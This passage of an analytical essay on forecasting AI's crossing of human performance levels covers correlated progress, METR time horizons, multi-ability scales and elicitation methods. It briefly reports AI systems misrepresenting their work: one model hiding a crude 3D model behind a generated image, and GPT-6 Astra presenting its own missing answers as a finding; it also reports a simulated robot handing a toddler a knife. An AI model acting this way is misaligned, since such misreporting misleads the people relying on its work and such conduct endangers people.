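Claudiness is a small effect, and it matters mainly because it bears on why the first component is so large. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" one, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only raise that ability. In the "contingent" one, abilities are separate and each takes its own work, but developers pay to improve all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look nearly the same in both worlds. Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent one, because Anthropic worked hard on programming and computer tasks and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced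 mathematics as a by-product. Epoch AI sees stronger evidence in developers' heavy spending on specialised training data for particular industries, which they would have less reason to do if all abilities improved together.

One way to tell the worlds apart would be to give models an unusual test that nobody had trained for and see whether the scores follow the general component. Haznitrama and colleagues did something close to this when they adapted three tests that psychologists use on patients and gave them to ten recent models. Average scores had a correlation of 0.86 with ordinary benchmarks, but scores on one part, a set of picture puzzles known as Raven's matrices, had a correlation of only 0.09 with the benchmark average. Neither figure is precise with so few models, and the tests are so old and famous that the training data surely includes descriptions of them.

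### The correlation that the argument needs

A forecaster who averages traversal times needs to know whether a quick crossing on one task makes a quick crossing on the next more likely. The factor studies instead measure whether a model that scores well on one test also scores well on another.

If every new model gains exactly the same number of points on two tests, the scores have a correlation of 1, but AI can still take different amounts of time to cross the human range on each. For example, if AI gains two points a year, and the human range is two points wide on one test and ten on the other, AI crosses the first in one year and the second in five. Putting $r = 1$ into the formula would count the two crossings as a single observation, although together they show that human ranges differ in width.

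The earlier formula for traversal time, $T = w/g$, helps to separate what the crossings share from what they don't. The width $w$ depends on the task and on how much people differ at it. The pace $g$, at which developers add effective compute, is largely common to every task that a given line of models performs. Taking logarithms,

$$\log T = \log w - \log g.$$

If widths vary independently from task to task, and pace varies independently of them from one line of models to another, the correlation between two traversal times in the same line is

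$$r = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\log g)}{\operatorname{Var}(\log g) + \operatorname{Var}(\log w)}.$$

When pace and width vary equally, $r$ is 0.5, and twenty crossings count as 1.9 independent ones. When the logarithm of width has three times the standard deviation of the logarithm of pace, $r$ is 0.1, and they count as 6.9. On this account, a model that passes people on twenty tests provides up to twenty observations of how wide the human range is, but only one of how fast developers are moving.

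Nobody appears to have published an estimate of this correlation. An estimate would need several separate lines of models, each with dated crossings at both a low and a high human level on the same set of tasks, and the dated record of general models has barely enough for one line. In the closest analysis, Epoch AI looked for a change of pace since 2023. Progress had sped up on three of its four measures (its capabilities index, an index of mathematics tests, and the length of task that models can complete, as measured by the evaluator METR), seemingly because of reasoning models. This fits a shared pace, but the measures aren't independent, since the capabilities index also includes mathematics tests. The measures also contain no human levels, so they can't be used to calculate a traversal time.

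### Counting by ancestry

Biologists had the same problem with species. In 1985 Joseph Felsenstein pointed out that related species aren't independent data points, because they share traits inherited from a common ancestor. In his worst case, forty species fall into two groups of twenty close relatives. A graph of two traits may then show a convincing correlation across forty dots only because the two groups' ancestors differed. The remedy was to compare each species with its nearest relative and use the differences as data, because those differences arose after the two lines split.

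Linguists do something similar with languages. *Computational Typology* (2025) split each language's features into a part shared with its family and a part specific to that language, and found that this fitted the data far better than treating languages as independent.

Researchers can check the ancestry of some language models. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) traced 21 public models with the same architecture to six that developers had trained from scratch, so the 21 form six unrelated groups. Companies often keep their models' ancestry secret, but a method called PhyloLM can estimate it from what the models write. As *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) explains, PhyloLM treats a prompt as a gene and the first four characters of a model's answer as a variant of that gene, then measures the genetic distance between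 models as a biologist would between populations.

The biological remedy fits AI models imperfectly. Animal species rarely pick up traits from distant relatives, but AI companies copy each other's published methods and may train on each other's outputs, so a family tree would miss some of the links between models. Comparing sister models would also remove the improvement they both inherited, which is much of what a forecaster wants to measure.

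The right unit therefore depends on the question. To learn how much human ranges vary in width, we can count tests, after merging near-duplicates such as the two history exams. To learn how often a new model crosses the human range on several tests at once, we should count releases, though successive releases from one company aren't independent. Counting model families removes most of that dependence but leaves a smaller sample. Ruan's 77 models belong to 21 families, and far fewer families have ever held a record on a major test. To predict how fast a future general AI built in a new way will cross the human range, we should count training methods. There have been perhaps two in the period of foundation models, pretraining on text and the later training for long reasoning, and developers built the second on top of the first.

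Results can depend on what counts as one model. Zhu decided before looking at the data that removing release date should lower the first factor's share by at least 15 percentage points. The share fell by 14.9 points across 96 rows when each setting of a model, such as low or high reasoning effort, was counted separately, and by 24.1 points across 89 rows when each model was counted once. By contrast, Ilić and Gignac cut 3,862 models to 591 by removing near-copies and got much the same results as with two larger selections. Near-copies therefore don't seem to have created their general factor, although models with different names can still share an ancestor.

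A forecaster can use several units at once, because the linguists' method extends to more levels, with tests inside releases, releases inside families and families inside training methods. But there are only two training methods, and one descended from the other, so no statistical technique can show much about how methods differ. The older record has the same problem because it contains only roughly two independent histories.

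### Dependence as evidence

The dependence that makes one model's twenty crossings a poor sample also makes it less plausible that skills still advance separately. If separate teams had built twenty specialised systems and all of them had passed people within a few months, that would have been a remarkable coincidence. When one training run produces all twenty crossings, the shared training explains the timing, and the same explanation will apply to the next run. In the averaging model of general ability, this dependence means the crossings provide little information about the typical width of a skill's curve, $w$, but it counts against treating each skill's crossing date as a separate draw from a wide spread, $s$. It doesn't show that $s$ is small, since skills that improve together can still cross years apart.

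Dependence also makes forecasts less certain. Suppose each of twenty traversal times has a standard deviation of two years. If they are independent, long and short ones largely offset each other in the average, which has a standard deviation of about five months. With a correlation of 0.8, the average's standard deviation is 1.8 years, almost as large as for a single skill. A chip shortage or a failed training method would delay all twenty crossings, and a breakthrough would speed them all up.

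How far the pattern extends to other skills depends on which of Epoch AI's two worlds is closer to the truth. In the deep world, untested skills are probably improving along with the twenty tested ones. In the contingent world, the twenty improve together because companies are paying for each of them, so a skill with no customers could stay far behind for years.

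## How one model's abilities differ across task types

Skills that improve at the same rate can still cross the human range years apart, because one may start much further behind. The claim that foundation models cross the human range in many domains together could therefore be wrong even if their abilities in those domains improve at similar rates.

### Time horizons in different domains

METR puts tasks on a common scale by timing people on them. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that it completes with a 50% success rate. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people are professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' relevant experience on average. They start each task with little background, as a new contractor would.

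A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long the model works. It doesn't place the model in the human range, because a trainee and a star programmer would need different times for the same task. A model's success also varies a lot among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but among tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third.

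METR's main tests cover software and research. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* extended the method to nine existing benchmarks, using scores that others had mostly already published. It assumed that a model's chance of success on a task is

$$p = c + \frac{1-c}{1 + e^{-\beta \log_2(h/t)}},$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the model's horizon, $c$ is the chance of guessing correctly, and $\beta$ is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If a benchmark had separate scores for easy and hard tasks, METR estimated both $h$ and $\beta$. If it had only an overall score, METR set $\beta$ to 0.6, the average on its own software tests, and looked for the $h$ that reproduced the score. At 0.6, doubling a task's length divides the odds of success by about 1.8.

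| Kind of task | Time horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Science questions, contest mathematics, programming | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2–6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen or a browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | measured differently | about 20 months |
| Questions about videos | no meaningful horizon | – |

Most of the domains improved at similar rates, with driving as the exception, but their levels of performance were much further apart. METR put computer use about two years behind the leading group. Some of that gap may have come from a narrow weakness. The OSWorld paper, which introduced one of the two computer-use tests, traced 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks.

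The method didn't suit questions about videos, because a video's length made only a modest difference to accuracy. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on clips under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. METR suspects that a longer video doesn't require more steps of reasoning, whereas a longer programming task usually does.

Many of the human times are rough. METR researcher Thomas Kwa timed himself on questions from one mathematics test and estimated times for another based partly on his experience taking the real contest four times. METR also warned that it had looked mostly at domains where AI is relatively good, and that people may tend to build benchmarks for domains where they expect progress soon.

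Later work suggests that the growth rates of time horizons are more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times on METR's own tasks. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

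Equal doubling times can reflect unequal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Computer-use horizons were only a few minutes long in early 2025. If the difficulty of computer-use tasks also rises little between two and 30 minutes, their doubling time made progress look more impressive than it was.

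### Work that is hard to check

In METR's latest measurements, from November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026) estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months on largely software tasks. Public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

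METR also gave models work that calls for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an account in MIT Technology Review, reports that models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score. The researchers found none of the designs useful, but they graded newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The grades for evaluation design improved, but they don't provide a doubling time to compare with the 3.6 months for software.

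The most likely reason for the gap is how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best when a computer can check the answer, which is possible in mathematics and programming but mostly not in choosing a research direction. According to *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon*, METR similarly suggested that models do better on MirrorCode, another software test, than on METR's own older tasks because MirrorCode's tasks have precise, checkable specifications, or because companies already train on similar ones.

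Even within research and software, models seem to do much worse on ordinary work than on benchmark tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that at an 80% success rate, the horizon implied by models' benchmark scores was 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found on its own staff's work, and 41 times as long as Google's equivalent. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend implies.

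The size of this gap is uncertain because Naam had to convert scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index into time horizons, and because some of the tasks that employees give a model may be impossible. A large gap is still plausible, even if 33 is the wrong number, because METR itself finds that models do worse on messy tasks and when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic checks.

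### Rising tides and crashing waves

METR's steep curve implies that AI progress will feel sudden to the people who do a particular task. Models fail at almost all tasks well beyond their horizon, and as the horizon passes a task's length, they go from usually failing at it to usually succeeding. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) call this a crashing wave in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. In a rising tide, success depends much less on task length, and models improve gradually at both short and long tasks.

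The MIT group started from the US Department of Labor's list of the tasks workers do in each occupation. It used GPT-4 to pick out those where a language model might cut the time needed by at least 10%, which removed purely physical work. It then wrote realistic examples of each task and gave them to more than 40 models. People with experience of the job rated the answers from 1 to 9, where a 7 meant a manager would accept the work as minimally sufficient without edits. The preliminary results are based on more than 17,000 ratings covering over 3,000 tasks.

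The curve was surprisingly flat. A tenfold increase in task length lowered the log-odds of success by only 0.31, enough to reduce a 60% success rate to 52%. With METR's $\beta$ of 0.6, the same increase would reduce success from 60% to about 17%.

The doubling time in the MIT data is 3.8 months, almost the same as METR's, but success rates rise much more slowly in the MIT data. The MIT curve of success against task length is flatter, so a smaller gain in success is enough to double the length of task that a model completes half the time. With METR's slope and a doubling every four months, success on a task that models complete 60% of the time would rise to about 90% in a year, compared with about 67% with the MIT slope and a doubling every 3.8 months. Mertens and colleagues' own estimate for the MIT data is slightly higher, at 8 to 11 percentage points a year.

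The flatness could be partly an artefact, because the raters estimated how long each task would take, and errors in those estimates would blur the relation between length and success. But the Remote Labor Index uses the times that professionals actually took on real freelance projects, and the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that success on it was also flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. Models couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly, but took minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours.

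If task length doesn't predict success across varied work, the kind of work must matter more. In the MIT data, average success ranged from 47% for legal tasks to 73% for installation, maintenance and repair (only the text-based parts of those jobs, such as writing up a fault). Mertens and colleagues found that newer models improved by roughly the same amount on short and long tasks, which supports the idea that skills rise together. However, their lowest passing grade is far below the best human work, so a 73% success rate doesn't mean that models have crossed expert level.

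### Four skills compared with people

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, whose single scale put models level with domain experts in May 2025, released a version with four scales in September 2026. It gives each person or model four abilities, $\theta_1$ to $\theta_4$, and gives each benchmark a weight for each ability. The expected score is

$$g + \frac{1-g}{1 + e^{-(a_1\theta_1 + a_2\theta_2 + a_3\theta_3 + a_4\theta_4 - D)}},$$

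where the $a$'s are the weights, $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $g$ is the score from guessing. Nobody told the computer what the four abilities were. It estimated them from the scores, and the Policy Lab named each one after the benchmarks that depended on it most.

| Ability | Typical tests | Best models, August 2026 | Projected crossings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Graduate-level science, hard mathematics | Above every human group | – |
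| Agentic work | Freelance projects, software repair | About level with skilled generalists | Committees of experts by mid-2027 |
| Abstract puzzles | ARC-AGI and similar tests | Above average people, below experts | Domain experts by spring 2027, top performers by mid-2028 |
| Older question-answering tests | Reading and general knowledge | Below people, but only older models took the tests | – |

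Under this model, a single AI system can be better than experts at one type of task and roughly as good as an educated non-specialist at another. The four-scale version predicted held-out scores far better than a single scale did.

However, its data cover only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark, or about six scores per test-taker. With so many gaps, repeated runs of the program produced different sets of abilities, so the Policy Lab added two assumptions. One is that a domain expert is at least as good as a skilled generalist at every ability, and a committee at least as good as one of its members. The other is that each new release in a family of models probably improves on the last.

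Both assumptions bear on whether skills move together. Nudging each release upwards makes abilities more likely to appear to rise in step. The claim that models are still below experts at puzzles depends partly on assuming that experts do at least as well as other educated people on puzzles that few experts have taken. A chemist may be no better than a historian at spotting a pattern in coloured squares.

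Even with these assumptions, four of the ten runs gave different estimates for people than the other six. They placed the human groups much lower on agentic work, which would mean that models will soon have passed every group, and slightly higher on puzzles, which would put the best models below the average person. The two sets of runs fit the scores equally well. Scientific ability was the steadiest result, hardly changing between the two sets.

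This scale is also the easiest to misread. On one set of chemistry questions, experts scored 43.3% and the best model scored 80.9%, but the questions range across all of chemistry, and a specialist who does badly on them may still know one area far better than any model. Every model since 2023 scores above the human groups on this scale. That conflicts with the single scale's date of May 2025, but it fits the Policy Lab's own comment that the tests reward breadth of recall more than doing science.

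### How quickly the weak areas are improving

AI models could once do hardly any freelance work. The Remote Labor Index gives an AI agent a client's brief and files for projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges compare the result with what a paid professional delivered. When the test came out in October 2025, the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

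That is close to what we would expect from a human rival. If a second, equally good freelancer redid every project, judges would rate the new work at least as good about half the time, or somewhat more often if they allowed ties. But this comparison makes AI look better than it is, because the second freelancer's failures would mostly be near misses, while an AI's can be worse. In July, the Center for AI Safety found that one AI model had covered up a crude 3D model of a bathroom with a picture from an image generator. Larger budgets and better scaffolds also account for some of the rise since October 2025.

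Judging such work takes skill too. An automatic judge that the centre had tuned on older models scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, while human judges scored it at 6.3%. Progress on tasks that are hard to check can therefore look faster than it is if developers leave the grading to AI.

Epoch AI tested models on 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the output by the standards Epoch applies to its staff. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of those standards on average. In one failure, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment with too low a limit on answer length, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a finding about the models it was testing.

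*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) found that none of six newer models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they score about the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt.

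These scores understate progress in one respect, because a test that drops tasks as models master them will always consist of tasks that models can't yet do. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

Some gaps have closed within months. In spring 2026, the leading models had trouble winning *Slay the Spire*, a strategy video game. Half a year later, the leading models won more than 90% of runs at its basic difficulty, Mantell and Stewart report in *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Computer use, which lagged badly in METR's 2025 study, has also improved. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a later version of the test, and takes roughly 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

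Robots are a harder case because language models learn mostly from text. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), models controlled a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised a task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 61 successes in 100 attempts. Most adults would presumably manage nearly all such household tasks with their own hands, so this score is probably still below the human range.

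Progress in robot control has suddenly sped up, though. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks robot controllers on a set of benchmarks. The share of tasks that the best controller completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, and then to 43% in the following three months. Language models now hold the top two places, ahead of every system built for robots. On precision tasks, Playground measured no progress in the year to August, then a 21-fold increase in the best controller's odds of success.

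Other tests suggest that general models reason about the physical world better than they act in it. In October 2026, the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻 reported in *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* that four leading language models beat specialised robot controllers at following instructions and understanding space. All four did worse than a specialised controller at general handling, such as opening doors and pouring. In one case, a model recognised a pot but gripped it awkwardly, then succeeded once someone told it to hold the handles.

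Models that make safe judgments in text can fail to make them when controlling a robot. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude models in six everyday situations, first described in writing and then with the model controlling a simulated robot. The same weights were used in both settings. In writing, the models nearly always behaved safely. With the robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so these rates don't describe normal use. Still, a high score on a written test of a skill may be a poor predictor of that skill in a physical setting.

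### What the gaps mean in years

If two domains have the same doubling time $D$, and the horizon in one is $R$ times as long as in the other, the slower domain will reach the faster one's present level after

$$\text{lag} = D \times \log_2 R.$$

METR estimates that models' time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter on computer use than on software and reasoning tasks. If time horizons double every four months, computer use lags by 21 to 27 months. For other comparisons, we can estimate the lag by dividing the gap in success rates by the yearly improvement, or by comparing the dates when AI crossed the human range on each task.

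| Comparison | Gap | Pace | Rough lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computer use behind programming, early 2025 | 40–100 times shorter horizon | Doubling every 4 months | 21–27 months |
| Company staff's own work behind benchmark tasks, 2026 | 33–41 times shorter horizon | Doubling every 3.6 months | 18–19 months |
| Legal tasks behind the text side of repair work | 26 percentage points | 8–11 points a year | 2.4–3.3 years |
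| Abstract puzzles behind science questions, at expert level | – | Crossings in 2023–2025 and 2027 | 2–4 years |

The estimates are crude, and the second is probably too low, because Naam found that the shorter horizon was also growing more slowly. Still, several unrelated methods give a lag of roughly two or three years between kinds of desk work. Differences between companies' models are much smaller. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee puts GPT-6 Astra three points behind Claude Fable 5.1 on software, a gap equal to less than three months of progress at the index's recent pace.

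These lags give a rough idea of $s$, the spread of crossing dates in the earlier averaging model. If each skill has a curve one year wide, as in the two fast cases, average ability would go from 10% to 90% of the human range in 3.6 years with $s$ at one year, and in 5.7 years with $s$ at two. Both times are much closer to the 2.9 years it takes when skills cross together than to the 26 years of the staggered case.

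Driving would trail other skills by a constant lag only if they all improved at the same rate, and they didn't. Tesla's software, doubling every 20 months, would improve eightfold in five years, while a skill that doubled every four months would improve about 33,000-fold. Driving would therefore fall further behind each year unless its pace changed, as the pace in robot control did in 2026. The tests also don't cover most of the economy. METR notes that management and nursing are the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, and that these benchmarks omit most of the key skills of both. If AI crosses the human range in such skills much later than in programming, the spread across all work will be wider than two years.

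## Crossings gained without new training

The lag between one kind of task and another can shrink without anyone training a new model. A model's result depends on both its weights and how people run them, so the same weights can score below a human baseline one month and above it the next. *Elicitation* means improving a trained model's performance without changing its weights. People do this by asking for written-out reasoning, taking a vote among many answers, connecting the model to tools, building a scaffold around it, or letting it reason for longer before it answers.

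### Reasoning in the prompt

A language model produces text one piece at a time, using everything it has written so far as input for the next piece. Writing out the steps before answering therefore gives it intermediate results to work from, which it lacks when it has to answer immediately.

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put solved examples before each question and compared ordinary examples, which showed only the answers, with ones that also showed the reasoning. With the reasoning included, the largest models more than doubled their scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, reached 95.4% at judging whether sentences about sport were plausible, compared with 84% for an unaided sports enthusiast.

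The content of the reasoning steps seems to matter. When the models wrote a row of dots instead, which gave them only extra computation, they did about as well as with no reasoning at all. Reasoning written after the answer didn't help either. The method also didn't help small models, which wrote fluent but illogical steps. Gains appeared only at around 100 billion parameters, so the prompt brought out an ability that only the larger models already had.

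*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, 2022) got a similar effect without any examples. Adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" raised one OpenAI model's score on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic problems, from 17.7% to 78.7%. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) used an automatic search to find a longer sentence that gave 82.0%, while "Let's think" on its own gave 57.5%. If a group of people had scored 60% on these problems, the model would have scored far below, slightly below or well above them, depending on the prompt.

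Tools help most where writing out the steps is error-prone. In Li, Liang and colleagues' *Chain of Code* (2023), a model wrote a short program for each question. A Python interpreter ran the lines it could, and the model supplied the results of the rest, such as whether a remark was sarcastic. One OpenAI model scored 84% this way on 23 hard tasks, compared with 72% when it only wrote out its reasoning. With the programs, it beat the average human rater overall and the best human rater on the algorithmic tasks. Some of the algorithmic tasks were long sums that are trivial for Python, so the model mainly had to write them down correctly.

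### Votes, and a prompt for medical exams

Because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, people can ask it the same question several times and take the most common answer. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one with probability $p$ on each independent attempt. With an odd number $n$ of attempts, the majority is right with probability

$$\sum_{k > n/2} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

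If $p$ is 60%, voting over five attempts gives 68% accuracy and voting over 25 gives 85%. If $p$ is 40%, the figures are 32% and 15%. Voting therefore makes a model more reliable on questions it usually gets right and less reliable on those it usually gets wrong.

*Medprompt*, a method from Microsoft, combines voting with worked reasoning. Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, tested it on MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. For each question, a program found five similar questions that GPT-4 had already answered correctly and showed GPT-4 its earlier reasoning on them. GPT-4 then answered the new question five times, with the answer options in a different order each time, and the program took the most common answer.

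GPT-4 scored 90.2% with Medprompt and 81.4% with a plain prompt. Med-PaLM 2, which Google had fine-tuned on medical material, scored 86.5%. With Medprompt, a general model outscored a medically tuned one without medical fine-tuning or prompts written by doctors. GPT-4 had already beaten the exam's pass mark by more than 20 points with a simple prompt, so this was not a crossing of a human level.

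Some of the nine-point gain may come from new weights. The 81.4% is the original GPT-4's score, but the same group later wrote that it had run Medprompt on GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version. In a later test that used GPT-4o throughout, the gain was smaller, from about 88% with a few examples to about 92% with Medprompt.

*From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024), the source of that test, also covers o1-preview, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering. Given only the question, o1-preview scored 96.0%. Adding five examples to the prompt lowered its score, and a more detailed description of the task helped only slightly. Taking a vote among several answers still helped, as did telling the model to reason for longer. Prompts may have added little partly because some MedQA questions have wrong or ambiguous answers, which left little room for improvement. But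 OpenAI had also trained into the model much of what Medprompt had supplied from outside. A plain prompt was therefore a much better measure of o1-preview's abilities than it had been of GPT-4's.

Running the whole MedQA test cost about $5 at 88% accuracy, $50 at 92%, and $500 at 96%, so each four-point gain raised the cost about tenfold. The 96% result used o1-preview with five votes.

OpenAI's o3 took this much further on ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the puzzle test. In results ARC Prize published in December 2024, o3 solved 75.7% of the puzzles using six samples and about $20 per puzzle. With 1,024 samples, it solved 87.5% and used about 172 times as much computation, or roughly $3,400 per puzzle at the same rate. The same weights therefore scored just below the crowd workers' 77% with six samples and clearly above it with 1,024, although the people and the model may not have been given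 the same puzzles.

### How much training a method replaces

Nine points on a medical exam and 61 points on arithmetic problems are hard to compare. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, put such gains into one unit by asking how much extra training would have had the same effect. Suppose a model trained with computation $C$ reaches some score with the help of a new method, and a model without the method would need computation $C'$ to reach that score. The *compute-equivalent gain* is

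$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}.$$

For worked reasoning, they compared two versions of PaLM, with 62 billion and 540 billion parameters. Google had trained both on the same amount of text, so training computation was proportional to size. On GSM8K, worked reasoning improved the smaller version by more than going up to the larger version would have. The gain was therefore at least

$$\frac{540}{62} \approx 9,$$

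or a little under one OOM. If effective compute grows by half an OOM a year, worked reasoning was worth nearly two years of progress on these problems. At one OOM a year, it was worth about 11 months.

| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of running the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Solved examples in the prompt | About 2 to more than 26, depending on the test | 5 to 50 times higher |
| Worked reasoning | More than 9 on many tests | 10 times higher |
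| A scaffold that searches through the model's own attempts | More than 10 in programming | About 80 times higher |
| Choosing the best of 100 solutions with a trained checker | More than 26 in mathematics | 200 times higher |
| Calculator, search engine and other tools | None in translation, more than 20 in mathematics and factual questions | Unchanged |

The checker and the tools are not pure elicitation because they needed some fine-tuning, but this used at most about 0.1% of the original training computation. With the programming scaffold, GPT-3.5 outperformed GPT-4 with an ordinary prompt. Someone using GPT-3.5 with the scaffold could therefore have reached a given human level in programming before someone using GPT-4 without it.

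Davidson and colleagues took these rough figures from other people's papers and had little confidence in any single one. They found smaller gains from worked reasoning in newer models.

A compute-equivalent gain acts like better algorithms in the formula for effective compute, except that it applies to one task at a time, so it can change the time between crossings. Tools that help with mathematics but not translation bring only the mathematics crossing forward. Medprompt, by contrast, raised scores by an average of 7.3 points on exams in subjects such as law, accounting and nursing, and by 7.1 points on the medical tests. A method like that brings many crossings forward together, so those crossings share a cause even when they come from different companies' models.

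### One game test under several scaffolds

In *ARC-AGI-3*, the player must work out the rules and the aim of an unfamiliar game by trial and error. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. About 500 members of the public tried the games, and the human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it.

GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, initially scored 13.3% on the public games of the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. ARC Prize's standard scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest actions once the record of the game grew too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the score rose to 38.3% when the company kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. The model also wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI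 estimated from the game logs that the average human tester had scored 48%. This figure is well below 100% because the official baseline leaves out people who failed to complete a level.

OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize then ran a similar comparison itself. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the next model on a non-public set of games, using two scaffolds. In the standard scaffold, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The other scaffold used OpenAI's own features for keeping and summarising reasoning.

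| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Cost | With OpenAI's memory features | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

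If the average person would also score about 48% on these games, GPT-6 Astra under the standard scaffold scored below the average person at medium effort and above at high effort. With OpenAI's features, the model no longer had to work out the game again before each move, and it scored above that average at every setting. At maximum effort, it also needed fewer actions than the official human baseline on 96% of levels. Runs with these features cost less at every setting, so the advantage did not come from a bigger budget.

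Claude Opus 5 may show an even larger jump. Strands Agents, which makes a free toolkit for building scaffolds, reports that the model scored 99.95% with Strands software, compared with an official score of 30.16%. The two scores may come from different sets of games, and a scaffold tuned on public games may do worse on new ones.

Software can also make up for using a much weaker model. ARC Prize gave its first 2026 milestone prize for ARC-AGI-3 to Tufa Labs, which had a small open model play the games by writing and running Python. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs later won the year's ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%. That score is higher than GPT-6 Astra's best result under the standard scaffold, though the contest may use different games and Tufa Labs may have added training by then.

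Some researchers distrust all such reruns. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford call it "benchmaxxing" to rerun a test under different conditions to get a better number. This biases results upwards. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of two points, the best of ten runs will be about three points too high on average. That could produce a false crossing when a model is close to the human level, but it cannot explain a rise of 37 points.

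ARC Prize now publishes both results. The standard scaffold is the same for every company's model, so it suits comparisons between models. The higher score is more informative for dating a crossing because it shows what the weights could do. OpenAI's two settings are also better evidence than a scaffold written for the games, since the company already used them in its ordinary products.

### Doctors without reference books

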